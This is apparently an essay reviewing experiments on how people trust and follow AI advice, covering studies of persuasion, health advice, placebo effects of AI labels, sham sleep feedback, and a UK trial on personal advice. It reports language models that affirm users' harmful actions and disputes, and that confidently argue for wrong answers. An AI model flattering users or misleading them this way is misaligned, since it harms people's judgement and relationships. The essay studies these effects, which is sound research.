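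Feedback therefore both raised and lowered reliance, as good calibration requires. But on the fifth question the assistant argued for the wrong answer regardless of its record, and 67% of the students with the reliable assistant gave up a correct answer that they had been almost sure of. Their trust was reasonable given what they had seen, but it led to overreliance because they could not tell from the assistant's record which of its answers would be wrong.

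### Trust that starts high

Most participants followed the assistant from the start, although Jones and colleagues had expected them to be wary until it proved reliable. In the first experiment, when the always-right assistant disagreed with students, it changed their minds 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The rate fell from 77% to 54% for the half-right assistant and from 56% to 35% for the always-wrong one. In the second experiment, where students saw no answers, the rates did not change systematically. Jones and colleagues conclude that seeing errors lowers people's trust in AI assistants more than seeing successes raises it. In the third experiment, feedback raised reliance on the always-right assistant from 38% to 67%, which suggests that feedback can also add trust.

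Much of the assistant's influence came from the conversation. In the third experiment, half of the students saw only a one-line message with the recommended answer and no reasons. On the final question, 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. The record of the one-line messages also mattered. Among students who saw the correct answers, 25% followed the message when earlier ones had been right, and 6% followed it when earlier ones had been wrong. People apparently learned how often the advice was right in much the same way with or without a conversation, and the conversation made the advice more persuasive whatever its record.

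The fourth experiment compared AI and human advisers in 386 American adults recruited online. Some of them advised other participants, arguing for whichever answer the researchers assigned, while GPT-5 advised the rest. Everyone who received advice saw the correct answers. Across all five questions, participants ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65%. The gap appeared on the first question, before either adviser had a track record. When the adviser disagreed with them on that question, 83% of participants switched to the AI's answer and 50% to the human's. A good record led people to follow only the AI more often. On the last question, people followed a human who had always been right 51% of the time and one who had been right half the time 45%, a difference that could be due to chance.

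These human advisers were ordinary participants who may have known no more about canoes than the people they advised, so the comparison doesn't show that people would prefer a chatbot's advice to that of a doctor or a sensible friend. The human advisers' messages were about a quarter as long as GPT-5's. Even when arguing for a right answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the AI. One told a participant that Mount Everest "isn't even a mile tall". Jones and colleagues suggest that weak explanations may have kept the human advisers from getting credit for being right. Of the participants who talked to GPT-5, 94% correctly judged that it was an AI, so mistaking it for a person doesn't explain why participants followed its advice.

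People also accept a good deal of wrong advice from ordinary chatbots, which mostly make occasional mistakes by accident rather than deliberately arguing for four wrong answers in a row. Ren (2026), in *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, gave Chinese undergraduates reasoning tasks and let some of them consult ChatGPT after their first answer. These students could ask follow-up questions, and nobody had told ChatGPT which side to take. They accepted 62.4% of its wrong recommendations and were more confident in their final answers than students who worked alone.

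The four experiments have other limits that are harder to dismiss. Participants earned nothing extra for right answers, so some may not have cared enough to argue. The five conversations took place in one sitting, while people may use a wellbeing tool for months. The fourth experiment had a broader sample but gave feedback to everyone who received advice. The finding that people fail to calibrate without feedback therefore comes only from psychology students at one American university.

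### When the outcome is only a rough guide

Most outcomes in life show less conclusively than the answer to a physics puzzle whether advice was right. An earlier experiment on speed dating is closer to those cases. In *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (2021), later published as *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2024), Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues asked people to predict whether couples who had met at a speed-dating event would want a second date. Participants saw each couple's ages, races, shared interests and ratings of each other, and gave a probability. They then saw an AI model's prediction and could revise their own. The researchers ran the experiment twice, with 800 people and then 711.

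After each couple, some participants learned whether there had been a second date. Some saw a bar chart of the factors behind the model's predictions, either for all couples or for that couple alone. Others got both the outcome and a chart, or neither. Seeing the outcomes raised the weight people gave to the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The explanations raised it by roughly 0.1 to 0.15, but these effects were not consistent. The result counts against a common belief that people distrust AI mainly because they can't see how it works.

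Greater trust improved accuracy only slightly. The model's predictions were more accurate than the participants' on average, so every group improved after seeing them. Error fell by 14.6% in the group given no feedback or explanation, and by 18.5% in the group given only feedback. In the second experiment, the extra improvement from feedback could have been due to chance.

How people's reliance changed from one couple to the next suggests why the gain was small. With feedback, people generally relied on the model more over time. But if following it had made their prediction worse for one couple, they relied on it less for the next, and their predictions became less accurate. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, also describes the opposite mistake. A user who thinks a second date has a 25% chance sees the model's estimate of 50% and moves to 75%, which is twice the distance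 to the model's estimate and so a weight of advice of 2.

It makes little sense to react strongly to a single outcome. If the model correctly gives each of ten couples a 70% chance of a second date, about three of them will still not have one. A participant who sees one of those three learns almost nothing about the model. The same is true of a user who takes a walk on an AI's advice and feels no better.

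Unlike the walker, the participants made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, so once they learned the outcome, they could work out how well they would have done without the advice.

### Experiments with health questions

Health questions are closer to wellbeing than physics questions are, and doctors can still judge many of the answers. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took questions that patients had posted on HealthTap, a website where doctors reply to the public. In three experiments, they showed 300 people a mix of the doctors' answers and answers from GPT-3, an early language model. The researchers used grades from four doctors to sort GPT-3's answers into high and low accuracy. *NEJM AI* published the study in 2025 as *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*.

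In the first experiment, people guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, although their average confidence was nearly 4 out of 5. In the second, 96 people judged the answers without knowing the source:

| Source of the answer | Share judged valid | Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | Tendency to follow the advice (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |
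| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors', and the differences in their tendency to follow the advice were not statistically significant. Shekar and colleagues warn that people may act on harmful advice.

The study is weaker evidence of this than its title suggests. An answer could count as low accuracy when most of the doctors had graded it "maybe", so some of these answers were doubtful rather than plainly wrong. The doctors also knew that an AI had written them. When six other doctors graded the whole set without knowing the sources, they found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3 and the HealthTap doctors. The participants were only imagining that they had the patient's problem, and they saw one short answer and could not ask follow-up questions.

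*Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption* (Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues, 2026) let participants check the AI by showing them a hospital's written instructions for a patient going home next to a version by the language model GPT-4o. Half of the participants saw an AI version with deliberate errors in important medical details. The first experiment, with 338 students, used three errors, and the second, with 563 online workers, used six. In both, people trusted the accurate versions more.

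But the difference was smaller among people who said they habitually relied on AI, a habit Ahmed and colleagues call learned dependency. An online worker with average dependency trusted accurate text 0.20 points more than inaccurate text on a five-point scale. This gap shrank by 0.46 points for each extra point of dependency. By these estimates, someone about 0.43 points above the average would trust both versions equally.

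The researchers randomly assigned the accuracy of the text but measured dependency with a questionnaire, so the experiments don't show that using AI made anyone less careful. People who tend to agree with questionnaire statements might report both high dependency and high trust, whatever they had just read. In the student experiment, the dependency and trust scales overlapped so much that they may not have measured different things.

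People can also get little benefit from a chatbot that can give the right answer. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford trial in which 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios written by doctors. One scenario described a young man with a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to work out what might be wrong and decide what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. The researchers randomly assigned some to use a language model, while a control group used their usual sources, such as a search engine. Those with the language model did not make better decisions than the control group.

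*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that models given the scenarios directly identified the right condition in 94.9% of cases, while participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. Bean and colleagues found that people often didn't know which details to mention, and that small changes in wording could produce very different replies. The replies also mixed good and bad suggestions, which participants struggled to tell apart. Too much trust was therefore only part of the problem, since the models often lacked the facts they needed to give good advice.

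Doctors also find it hard to tell good AI advice from bad. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model's help. When a physician's first answer was wrong and the AI was right, they switched 64.3% of the time. When their first answer was right and the AI was wrong, they kept it only 64.6% of the time. Supporting citations made physicians more likely to follow the AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. They accepted 77% of the right advice with a citation and 34% without one, and they resisted 35% of the wrong advice with a citation and 92% without one.

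### What newer models may change

GPT-3 is several generations old, so the share of its answers that doctors found doubtful (44%) can't be applied to today's chatbots. Newer models still make serious mistakes, however. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, GPT-5.5 gave the highest share of acceptable answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, but all three models tested made major safety errors. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service, advised waiting a day or two in more than half of the cases that needed emergency care. In borderline cases, its advice tended to be less urgent if the patient's family or friends had played down the symptoms. A chatbot's advice about a quarrel or a bad week depends at least as much on how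 the user describes the situation.

More medical knowledge could do little to solve the problem in the Oxford trial, because the models already identified nearly every condition when they had the full scenario. A newer model could do better by asking for the details that people leave out. That would improve the advice, so users would benefit even if they were no better at judging it.

Newer models may be right more often but give users fewer hints when they are wrong. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 abandoned a wrong assigned answer in 4.6% of conversations on the questions that both it and GPT-5 discussed. GPT-5 never did so in 702 conversations.

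### What follows when nobody can mark the advice

Jones and colleagues list interpersonal matters among those where people may never get decisive feedback. If people can calibrate their reliance only when they learn the right answers, we should expect users of wellbeing tools to rely about equally on good and bad ones. This wouldn't necessarily mean that they trust the tools too much. Following nearly every suggestion works well with an excellent tool but badly with a poor one, and users can't tell which kind they have.

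Users of wellbeing tools do get some feedback, because they notice how they feel afterwards, but this could be worse than no feedback at all. If a user's mood lifts on 60% of low evenings without help, even a worthless suggestion will seem to work 60% of the time. The assistant in the first experiment was right only half the time, and students who had seen this still followed it on 80% of the questions they were unsure about. Moods differ from physics puzzles, but ordinary recovery could plausibly keep a user's trust in a useless tool high for a long time.

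One could reply that people know their own lives much better than they know physics. The students were guessing about canoes, so they had little to check the assistant against. A user who knows that the friend works nights, or that the last message made things worse, can reject a bad suggestion without feedback. Earlier studies with human advisers support this. Jones and colleagues explain that people guessing the dates of historical events could recognise good advisers without seeing the answers, perhaps because they knew enough to spot an absurd guess.

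The experiments with AI also give the reply some support. When Jones and colleagues combined their data, participants who were 50% confident in their answer were about as easy to talk into a wrong answer as a right one. Among those who were 90% confident, the assistant was about 17 percentage points more successful when it argued for the right answer. If people are surer about their own lives than about puzzles, they should be harder to mislead about their lives.

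But confidence only partly protected participants from wrong advice. The students in the third experiment were right about the final question and 95% sure of their answer, yet the always-wrong assistant still changed the minds of 48% of those who got no feedback. Confidence was also a poor sign of knowledge, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People who rated themselves more expert in a subject answered more accurately but were no harder to persuade. Those who enjoyed thinking hard about problems were somewhat harder to persuade.

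Spotting bad advice did not make students warier of the assistant either. In the first four conversations without feedback, they rejected its wrong answers more often than its right ones. Yet on the fifth question they followed the always-wrong assistant as readily as the always-right one. Jones and colleagues suggest that the students were sure enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable. A user might similarly dismiss a silly suggestion about a friend and then accept the next one, about sleep.

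Knowing one's own life also doesn't mean knowing what would improve it. The user knows what the friend said last week but can only predict whether a message tonight would help, and people are most likely to ask a chatbot when they are unsure. Strong feelings could make them defend their own view harder than students defend an answer about canoes. They would then reject some bad advice, but also good advice they didn't want to hear.

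One small experiment asked people to judge advice about themselves. Shamszare and Choudhury (2026), in *Prediction of a task-specific AI-reliance choice*, analysed data from 60 engineering students who had reported signs of depression or ADHD. The students filled in a standard ADHD questionnaire, and an app then showed them two results side by side, one labelled as a doctor's and the other as an AI's. The doctor-labelled result matched the student's own answers. The app picked the AI-labelled result at random from plausible alternatives, so it matched only occasionally. When asked which source they trusted more, 40 of the 60 students chose the AI.

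Self-knowledge did not lead most of these students to the result that matched their answers, even though they had just answered questions about their own attention and habits. But someone can know how often they lose their keys without knowing how a questionnaire scores it. The AI label may also have attracted some students regardless of what the result said. Because that label always appeared on the random result, the experiment can't separate the effect of the label from the effect of the result itself.

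## Experiments on what makes advice feel trustworthy and helpful

In the ADHD experiment, the "AI" label may have led students to trust the result, whatever it was. Other researchers have tested such influences directly. They keep the quality of the help the same, or give no help, and change something else, such as what people expect, the feedback a device gives them about themselves, or whether a reply takes their side. If people then trust the help more or feel better, better help can't be the reason.

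### A personalised machine that did nothing

Wellbeing apps often tell users that suggestions were chosen for them individually. Tailoring advice to someone's data may improve the advice, but simply being told that it is tailored may also make the person feel better. In *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023) tested the second effect on its own by using a fake pain-relief machine.

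In the main experiment, 85 healthy young adults came to a room full of medical equipment at a Canadian university. An experimenter heated patches of each person's forearm to find which temperatures felt mildly or strongly painful. Everyone then gave a saliva sample for a sham genetic test and wore electrodes for a sham skin test. The experiment also used a defunct electrical stimulator with flashing lights, a hidden buzzer and a barely perceptible current that was too weak to reduce pain. The experimenter told one group that their test results would guide the machine's settings, and turned its dials to match while they watched. The other group believed the tests only checked whether they could take part. Instead of the explanation about settings, they heard about hospital painkillers for about the same length of time.

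The next stage gave both groups a reason to believe the machine worked. An assistant who did not know which group each person was in applied bursts of painful heat, and secretly used much milder heat whenever the machine was on. After a short break, the assistant applied the same heat whether the machine was on or off. People who thought the machine was personalised rated the pain 5.8 points lower out of 100 with it on (an 11% fall), while the others rated it 1.4 points lower (3%). Ratings of the pain's unpleasantness fell by 16% and 3% respectively.

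The label therefore raised ratings by about 4 points out of 100. The standardised effect was 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.36, so the true effect could be very small. A pilot with 17 people had suggested 0.50. The only outcome was self-reported, and some people may have wanted to please researchers who had gone to a lot of trouble for them. However, the assistant who ran the ratings could not have revealed which answer the researchers wanted. People with a stronger wish to be different from others seemed to benefit more from the personalised machine, but that result comes from an exploratory analysis.

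The experiment involved neither AI nor advice, but it shows a difficulty in judging any personalised tool. Suppose that a generic suggestion lifts mood on 60% of low evenings, that fitting it to the user's data adds 2 percentage points, and that calling it personalised adds another 5. A trial that compares fitted suggestions described as personalised with generic ones described as generic will find a benefit of 7 points, and the tool's makers could easily credit their data for all of it. To isolate the 2 points that came from the data, researchers would need another group that receives generic suggestions described as personalised. The UK trial that followed people after AI advice has the same problem with personalisation.

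### Help from an AI that did not exist

The word "AI" can raise expectations in a similar way. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, asked people to unscramble words online. In the better controlled of their two experiments, 75 people attempted 40 puzzles with supposed AI support and 40 without. The researchers told them the AI would read their heart rate and facial expressions through the webcam and adjust the difficulty to suit them, but there was no AI and nothing adjusted the puzzles.

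| | With the sham AI | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve, out of 40 | 24.4 | 21.1 |
| Puzzles they solved | 24.5 | 24.3 |

People predicted almost exactly how well they would do with the sham AI, but underestimated how well they would do alone. Afterwards, they still rated their performance higher with the AI than without it, although they did not find the puzzles they did with the AI any less work.

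In the other experiment, with 255 people, the researchers told one group that each mistake would make the next puzzle easier and each right answer would make it harder. The puzzles actually came in random order, which an attentive participant might have noticed. But this group rated the puzzles as better adapted than did people who expected no adaptation (4.3 against 3.5 on a seven-point scale), and also rated their own performance higher. They solved 71.1% of the puzzles, against 70.6% in the group that heard no story. A third group heard the webcam story, which did not significantly raise expectations this time, so mentioning an AI does not always raise them.

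Researchers often describe a new system to participants and then ask how well it worked. Kosch and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a sham version. Few wellbeing trials can easily do this, and comparing an app with a waiting list doesn't control for expectations either, because only the people who get the app have any reason to expect help from it.

A natural precaution would be to lower people's expectations of the AI. Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt*, tried this with 64 people, who saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and pressed a key to show which of two it was. Half of the time, the screen showed that an AI was adjusting the pace to their stress levels, which it supposedly read through electrodes on their fingers. About half had read that the system improved performance and reduced stress, and the others that it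 worsened performance, raised stress, and was "unreliable" and "risky".

On average, participants estimated that they would get, or had got, 142 out of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it, and the two descriptions made no clear difference to this gap. Kloft and colleagues call this an AI performance bias. They repeated the negative description with 90 people online, some of whom had to answer questions correctly to show they understood it. Even these people expected to do slightly better and faster with the AI, although they no longer expected more right answers.

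Objective performance in the letter experiment improved slightly with the sham AI. People answered in 604 milliseconds instead of 611 and got 90.1% right instead of 89.4%, which is about one and a half more letters out of 200. Practice improved speed more, since people were 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the session than in the first. Reported workload and skin conductance, a sign of bodily arousal, did not change with the sham AI. Belief may not have caused the gain in performance, because the gain did not depend on whether people said afterwards that they had believed in the AI.

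People also form beliefs about what a chatbot is for. In a 2023 experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, people talked to a mental-health chatbot after reading that it was caring, that it had no motives, or that it was manipulative. The chatbot was the same in every case, but those who believed it was caring found it more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. Purpose is one of Lee and See's three bases for trust, and in this experiment a sentence from the researchers was enough to shape what people believed about it. The researchers chose what people read but couldn't control what they believed, so some of the difference may come from how much people already liked chatbots.

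### Being told how one feels

People can compare a device's reading of their feelings with how they actually feel, so feelings might seem harder to influence than expectations about puzzles. In *Dice in the Black Box*, Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2017) asked 12 people to write about three events from the past three days that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, they saw a moving gauge on the screen, captioned as an algorithm's assessment of how positive or negative their writing was. In fact, the gauge moved at random with each longer word, while drifting slowly up or down.

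The median rating of the gauge's accuracy was 5 out of 7, or "slightly accurate". Several people tested it by typing happy words, and some were still convinced it was accurate. One saw the needle rise after "father" and "trust" and came up with a reason for each. When the reading was plainly wrong, people made excuses for it, such as "I did not give it enough to work with". Three wrote as if the algorithm might have detected how they really felt, despite what they had typed.

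Twelve people are too few to estimate how common this is, and four of them used early versions that the researchers were still fixing. A gauge that can only drift up or down will also seem right to many users by luck. The excuses are a more useful finding, because a user who explains away every wrong reading can test a tool for months without learning anything. Springer and colleagues describe similar deference to KnowMe, a program that inferred personality from social media posts. Users hesitated to correct its descriptions even when they disagreed.

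*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018) reports a larger experiment, in which 64 people saw readings of their skin conductance. The system presented the readings to some as a sign of being "alert and engaged", to others as a sign of being "stressed", and to a control group with no interpretation. Skin conductance reflects arousal of any kind, so either description could sound plausible. The description significantly changed what participants thought they were feeling. They reported ways of testing the system, as Springer's participants had, but still deferred to it. Some overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. That belief is probably widespread, since many of the 188 people surveyed for the same research expected automatic trackers to measure their emotions objectively.

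The clearest figures come from an experiment on sleep. *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (2018) describes how 63 people with insomnia wore a watch designed to estimate sleep from movement. When they got up, the watch showed them false feedback that the researchers had chosen at random. It showed 31 people that they had slept well and 32 that they had slept badly. By the evening, the people shown bad feedback felt 0.79 standard deviations less alert than those shown good feedback, and 0.55 standard deviations sleepier or more tired. A difference of 0.79 means that someone shown good feedback would feel more alert than someone shown bad feedback about 71% of the time.

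However, the groups' scores on a computerised test of vigilance differed by only 0.12 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. The false reading may have changed how people described their day without changing how well they functioned, or a real difference may have been too small for this test to detect with 63 people. Semler and Harvey (2005) point out that people with insomnia commonly report sleepiness and poor concentration, but that most studies using a standard test of how fast they fall asleep in the daytime have not found them sleepier than others. A gap between reports and tests is therefore not unusual in this group. Everyone in the experiment received feedback, so we don't know whether the good news helped, the bad news did harm, or both.

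This creates a timing problem for a tool that learns from its users. If a user of HealthGuru, the sleep chatbot, sees their ring's sleep score in the morning and then rates how rested they feel, the score will partly shape the rating. The two will tend to agree even when the ring is wrong, which will make the ring seem accurate. An app can reduce this problem by asking how the user feels before it shows the score.

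### Replies that take the user's side

A chatbot can also please people by agreeing with them, and on personal matters this often means telling them that they acted well. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how often 11 language models do this. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful actions such as lying or forging a signature, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which the writer described a dispute and other users voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the disputes and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

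Overall, Cheng and colleagues report that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to mean 49 percentage points, because the human rate for the Reddit posts was 0% by design, and a percentage increase from zero can't be calculated. On general advice, people affirmed the asker's action 39% of the time and the models 87%. These rates count only replies that clearly took a side, which for a typical model were about 885 of its replies to 3,027 requests. The models included GPT-4o and members of the Llama 3 family, which newer models have since overtaken, so today's rates may be different. Records of actual use are better evidence of how often real conversations are sycophantic.

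The effect of such replies on people is less tied to particular models. In two of the three experiments, participants imagined themselves as the person in the wrong in a dispute adapted from the forum. They read a reply that either affirmed what they had done or criticised it. In the third, they recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns. The chatbot's instructions were either to affirm them or not to. Participants then rated how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise put things right, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The table gives the average difference that an affirming reply made, compared with a critical one:

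| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with a warm or neutral tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, with a reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, in a live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smallest for people's own conflicts, where they knew the other person and had already formed an opinion. Half a point is still a lot for one short conversation. Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, which are closer to behaviour than ratings are. The share of letters that apologised or admitted fault was 75% after critical replies and 50% after affirming ones.

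Participants nevertheless rated the quality of the affirming replies 9 to 15% higher. In the imagined disputes with varied tone and in the live chats, they also trusted the source's competence and integrity about 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to come back with similar questions. Many described a chatbot that had merely echoed their own view as "objective" or "fair". In the experiment with labels, people who saw the adviser as more objective were also more strongly swayed by it. The affirming replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things, which may partly explain their effect.

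Participants trusted the reply more and rated it higher when it was labeled as written by a human rather than an AI. But an affirming reply changed their view of the dispute just as much under either label. Warning users that advice comes from an AI might therefore lower their trust without making the advice less influential.

The experiments had no neutral condition, so the gap could come from affirming replies that made people surer of themselves, from critical replies that made them less sure, or from both. Cheng's team found that people often took supposedly neutral replies as approval, so a chatbot may encourage a user just by staying polite. In the live chats, nobody had voted on the participants' own conflicts, so some participants may well have been in the right, and for them the critical chatbot gave the worse advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence that people trust a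 reply more for agreeing with them even when it is wrong, if one accepts the forum's verdict as the standard. All the participants lived in the United States, and people elsewhere may judge such disputes differently.

### A friendly tone and the decision to check

Agreement often comes with a friendly tone, but the two are different. In one experiment, Cheng's team made some replies warm and informal and others machine-like. Tone did not significantly affect how far people felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the conflict. It affected only how far they trusted the adviser's integrity, and that effect depended on whether the reply affirmed them.

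Tone might matter more when it determines whether people check an answer. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six hard factual questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot gave each participant three right answers and three wrong ones. Participants could question the chatbot further, search the web or consult another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. For about half the participants, the chatbot used a neutral tone. For the others, it gave the same answers with emojis, opened with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the topic together.

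Warmth did not significantly change whether people checked the answers, which depended mostly on the person. Of the participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 never did. People who trusted chatbots more in general were less likely to check, but the researchers asked about this trust only after the task, so the answers people had just seen might have affected it.

When the chatbot was wrong, warmth roughly doubled the odds that people agreed with it (p = 0.030). Yazan and colleagues conclude that a warm style leads to overreliance by making people agree with wrong answers. But the estimated effect for right answers was nearly as large and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The effect across all answers was not statistically significant either (p = 0.077). A more cautious reading is that warmth may make people agree more often whether the chatbot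 is right or wrong. Warmth also did not significantly reduce people's accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. The two styles differed only modestly in perceived warmth, which people rated at 4.8 out of 7 for the neutral chatbot and 5.7 for the warm one.

Many participants misjudged when to doubt the chatbot. Those who thought a question was too hard for it agreed with it less, so they avoided some of its errors but also rejected some correct answers. Participants who consulted another AI were more accurate, though they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Visiting ordinary websites was not associated with better accuracy. A second AI may be less helpful with a personal problem, because the user gives it the same one-sided account and it may repeat the first one's mistake.

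The two experiments suggest that what a reply approves of has more influence than how warmly it is written. A developer who removes the emojis and exclamation marks could therefore leave most of the sycophancy in place.

### Is feeling helped enough?

One could object that these experiments apply the wrong test. The number of puzzles someone solves matters, but a person who turns to an app on a bad evening mainly wants to feel better. If a belief makes pain hurt less or a day feel less tiring, that is a real benefit. Kosch's team cites earlier research in which made-up feedback about people's bodies reduced their anxiety. Expectation can also make good advice more helpful. If a user enjoys an evening walk more because an app picked it, there seems little reason to spoil that enjoyment, since the walk costs little and does most people no harm.

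This argument works best for a single harmless suggestion and less well once the user draws conclusions from it. Suppose that the walk itself has no effect on mood, but that believing in it raises the chance of a better evening from 60% to 70%. A user who compared 700 evenings would find the improvement and correctly conclude that following the app's suggestions helps. They would probably also conclude that the app understands them. If it later suggested confronting a sister or cutting down on sleep, they would trust it more, though those evenings gave no evidence that the content of its advice was good. A placebo effect also can't help anyone choose between tools, because a worthless tool can be called personalised as easily as a good one.

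People can also feel better without being fitter for a task. Those whose watch reported a good night felt more alert all day but did not perform significantly better on the vigilance test. Someone who has slept four hours and gets a flattering score may wrongly feel ready for a long drive. A low score can also make people feel tired on an ordinary day, and anyone defending useful illusions would have to count the users who felt worse because of their readings. It's unclear how long any benefits would last, because the experiments on expectation took place in single sessions and the false sleep readings covered one day.

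The case for validation is stronger. A person who is very upset may need some sympathy before they can consider anyone else's point of view, and a lecture could end the conversation. Some people also blame themselves too readily. Cheng's team gives "You did what's right for you" as an example of a sycophantic reply to someone who thinks they did something wrong, but that reply could be accurate as well as kind if the user had stood up to a bullying relative. Being less willing to repair a relationship isn't always a loss either, because some relationships are better left unrepaired.

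A chatbot can recognise that someone is hurt without deciding who was right. It usually hears only one side, so it has little basis for siding with the user. The experiments measured approval of people's actions, not sympathy with their feelings. A chatbot could say that a quarrel with a friend sounds painful and then ask what the friend might have been thinking, which would be supportive and still give the user something to reconsider. Cheng and colleagues did not test people in acute distress, and they reported outcomes about the conflict and the adviser, not the participants' mood. Their results therefore don't show how much validation people in acute distress need, or whether the comfort it brings outweighs the harm to their judgement.

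Tools that learn from ratings will tend to favor affirming replies over challenging ones, even if nobody decides that they should. Suppose a bandit algorithm chooses between the two and takes the user's rating as its reward. If users rate affirming replies higher, as they did in all three experiments, the algorithm will offer them more and more often. Asking "do you feel better?" would probably not correct this, because someone who has just been told they were right may well feel better that evening. Any damage to the friendship would come later, so the rating would not reflect it.

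## The UK trial that followed people after AI advice

Most of the experiments described so far ended within a session, so they can't show what people do afterwards with advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 adults talked to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked them whether they had followed its advice and how they were feeling.

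The researchers recruited a broadly representative sample of the UK population online in July 2025. Participants filled in questionnaires about their mood, health, work and social life. They also chose one topic from health, careers and relationships and answered 16 questions about it, such as whether they often had difficulty sleeping or had chosen the wrong career. Most then discussed one such problem with GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people were using at the time. The researchers told everyone that the advice came from an AI and that they should treat it with caution. About 95% of participants completed the follow-up.

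GPT-4o worked from one of eight sets of instructions, which combined three choices:

- **Safety.** The model received either a brief instruction to keep the user safe or a long list of precautions, such as checking whether a suggestion might be unsuitable for this person.
- **Actionability.** It could give any advice that might help, or it had to make any advice specific. The researchers' examples of specific advice include avoiding coffee for a few hours before bed. They counted "try to work less" as too vague.
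- **Personalisation.** It saw either just the user's answer about the problem they had picked, or also their demographic details and questionnaire responses.

A ninth group, the controls, talked to GPT-4o about a hobby or interest. The researchers assigned people evenly to the nine groups, so only 256 of the 2,302 participants were controls. In every group, a second AI model checked each reply and blocked any it classified as harmful.

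### Three in four said they followed the advice

At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of the controls. The controls had also received advice, because GPT-4o made suggestions about hobbies too, about 0.4 per exchange. The difference of 16 percentage points (95% interval 10 to 22) is unlikely to be due to chance.

The meaning of "followed" is less clear, because the main measure was a single yes or no for a whole conversation, which could contain many suggestions. If someone had a 13% chance of acting on any one suggestion, the chance of acting on at least one would be 57% with six suggestions and 75% with ten. People who discussed problems received more advice than the controls, so they could have reported following it more often without finding any single suggestion more convincing. Consistent with this, people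 were more likely to report following advice if their conversation had contained more of it, but the researchers did not control the amount, so they can't say that it was the cause.

Some people would also have made the same changes without the chatbot. A person who picks sleep as their problem has probably already thought of going to bed earlier, and may have been about to try it. The controls don't show how often this happened, because nobody asked them whether they had changed anything about their sleep, job or relationships. To find out, the researchers would have needed a group that named a problem, received no advice about it and later reported what they had done.

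The reports may also be inaccurate. Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. Some may also have wanted to seem consistent with what they said straight after the conversation about how far they intended to follow the advice. The 75.6% is therefore better read as the share of people who said they had done something the chatbot suggested than as the share whose behaviour the chatbot changed.

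People followed advice about health most often (73.0%), then relationships (70.5%) and careers (64.8%). Only the difference between health and careers was statistically significant. One possible reason for it is that avoiding coffee in the evening is easier to manage within three weeks than finding a new job. All three rates are below the overall rate of 75.6%, and the article does not explain why, so they are more useful for comparing topics than on their own.

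### Who followed, and what they were following

The odds of following the advice were about 1.6 times as high for religious participants as for non-religious ones. Younger people and those who used chatbots more were also somewhat more likely to follow it, while gender and education made no clear difference. Luettgau and colleagues don't know why. These groups may be more inclined to accept advice from an AI, or they may have raised problems that were easier to act on.

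The best predictor of whether people followed the advice was whether they had said they intended to. Once the researchers took this into account, ratings of how concrete, safe or valuable the advice was added little to the prediction, but people who found the advice more surprising were still slightly more likely to follow it. One possible explanation is that they hadn't already thought of it. Surprising advice may also be easier to remember when a researcher asks about it two weeks later.

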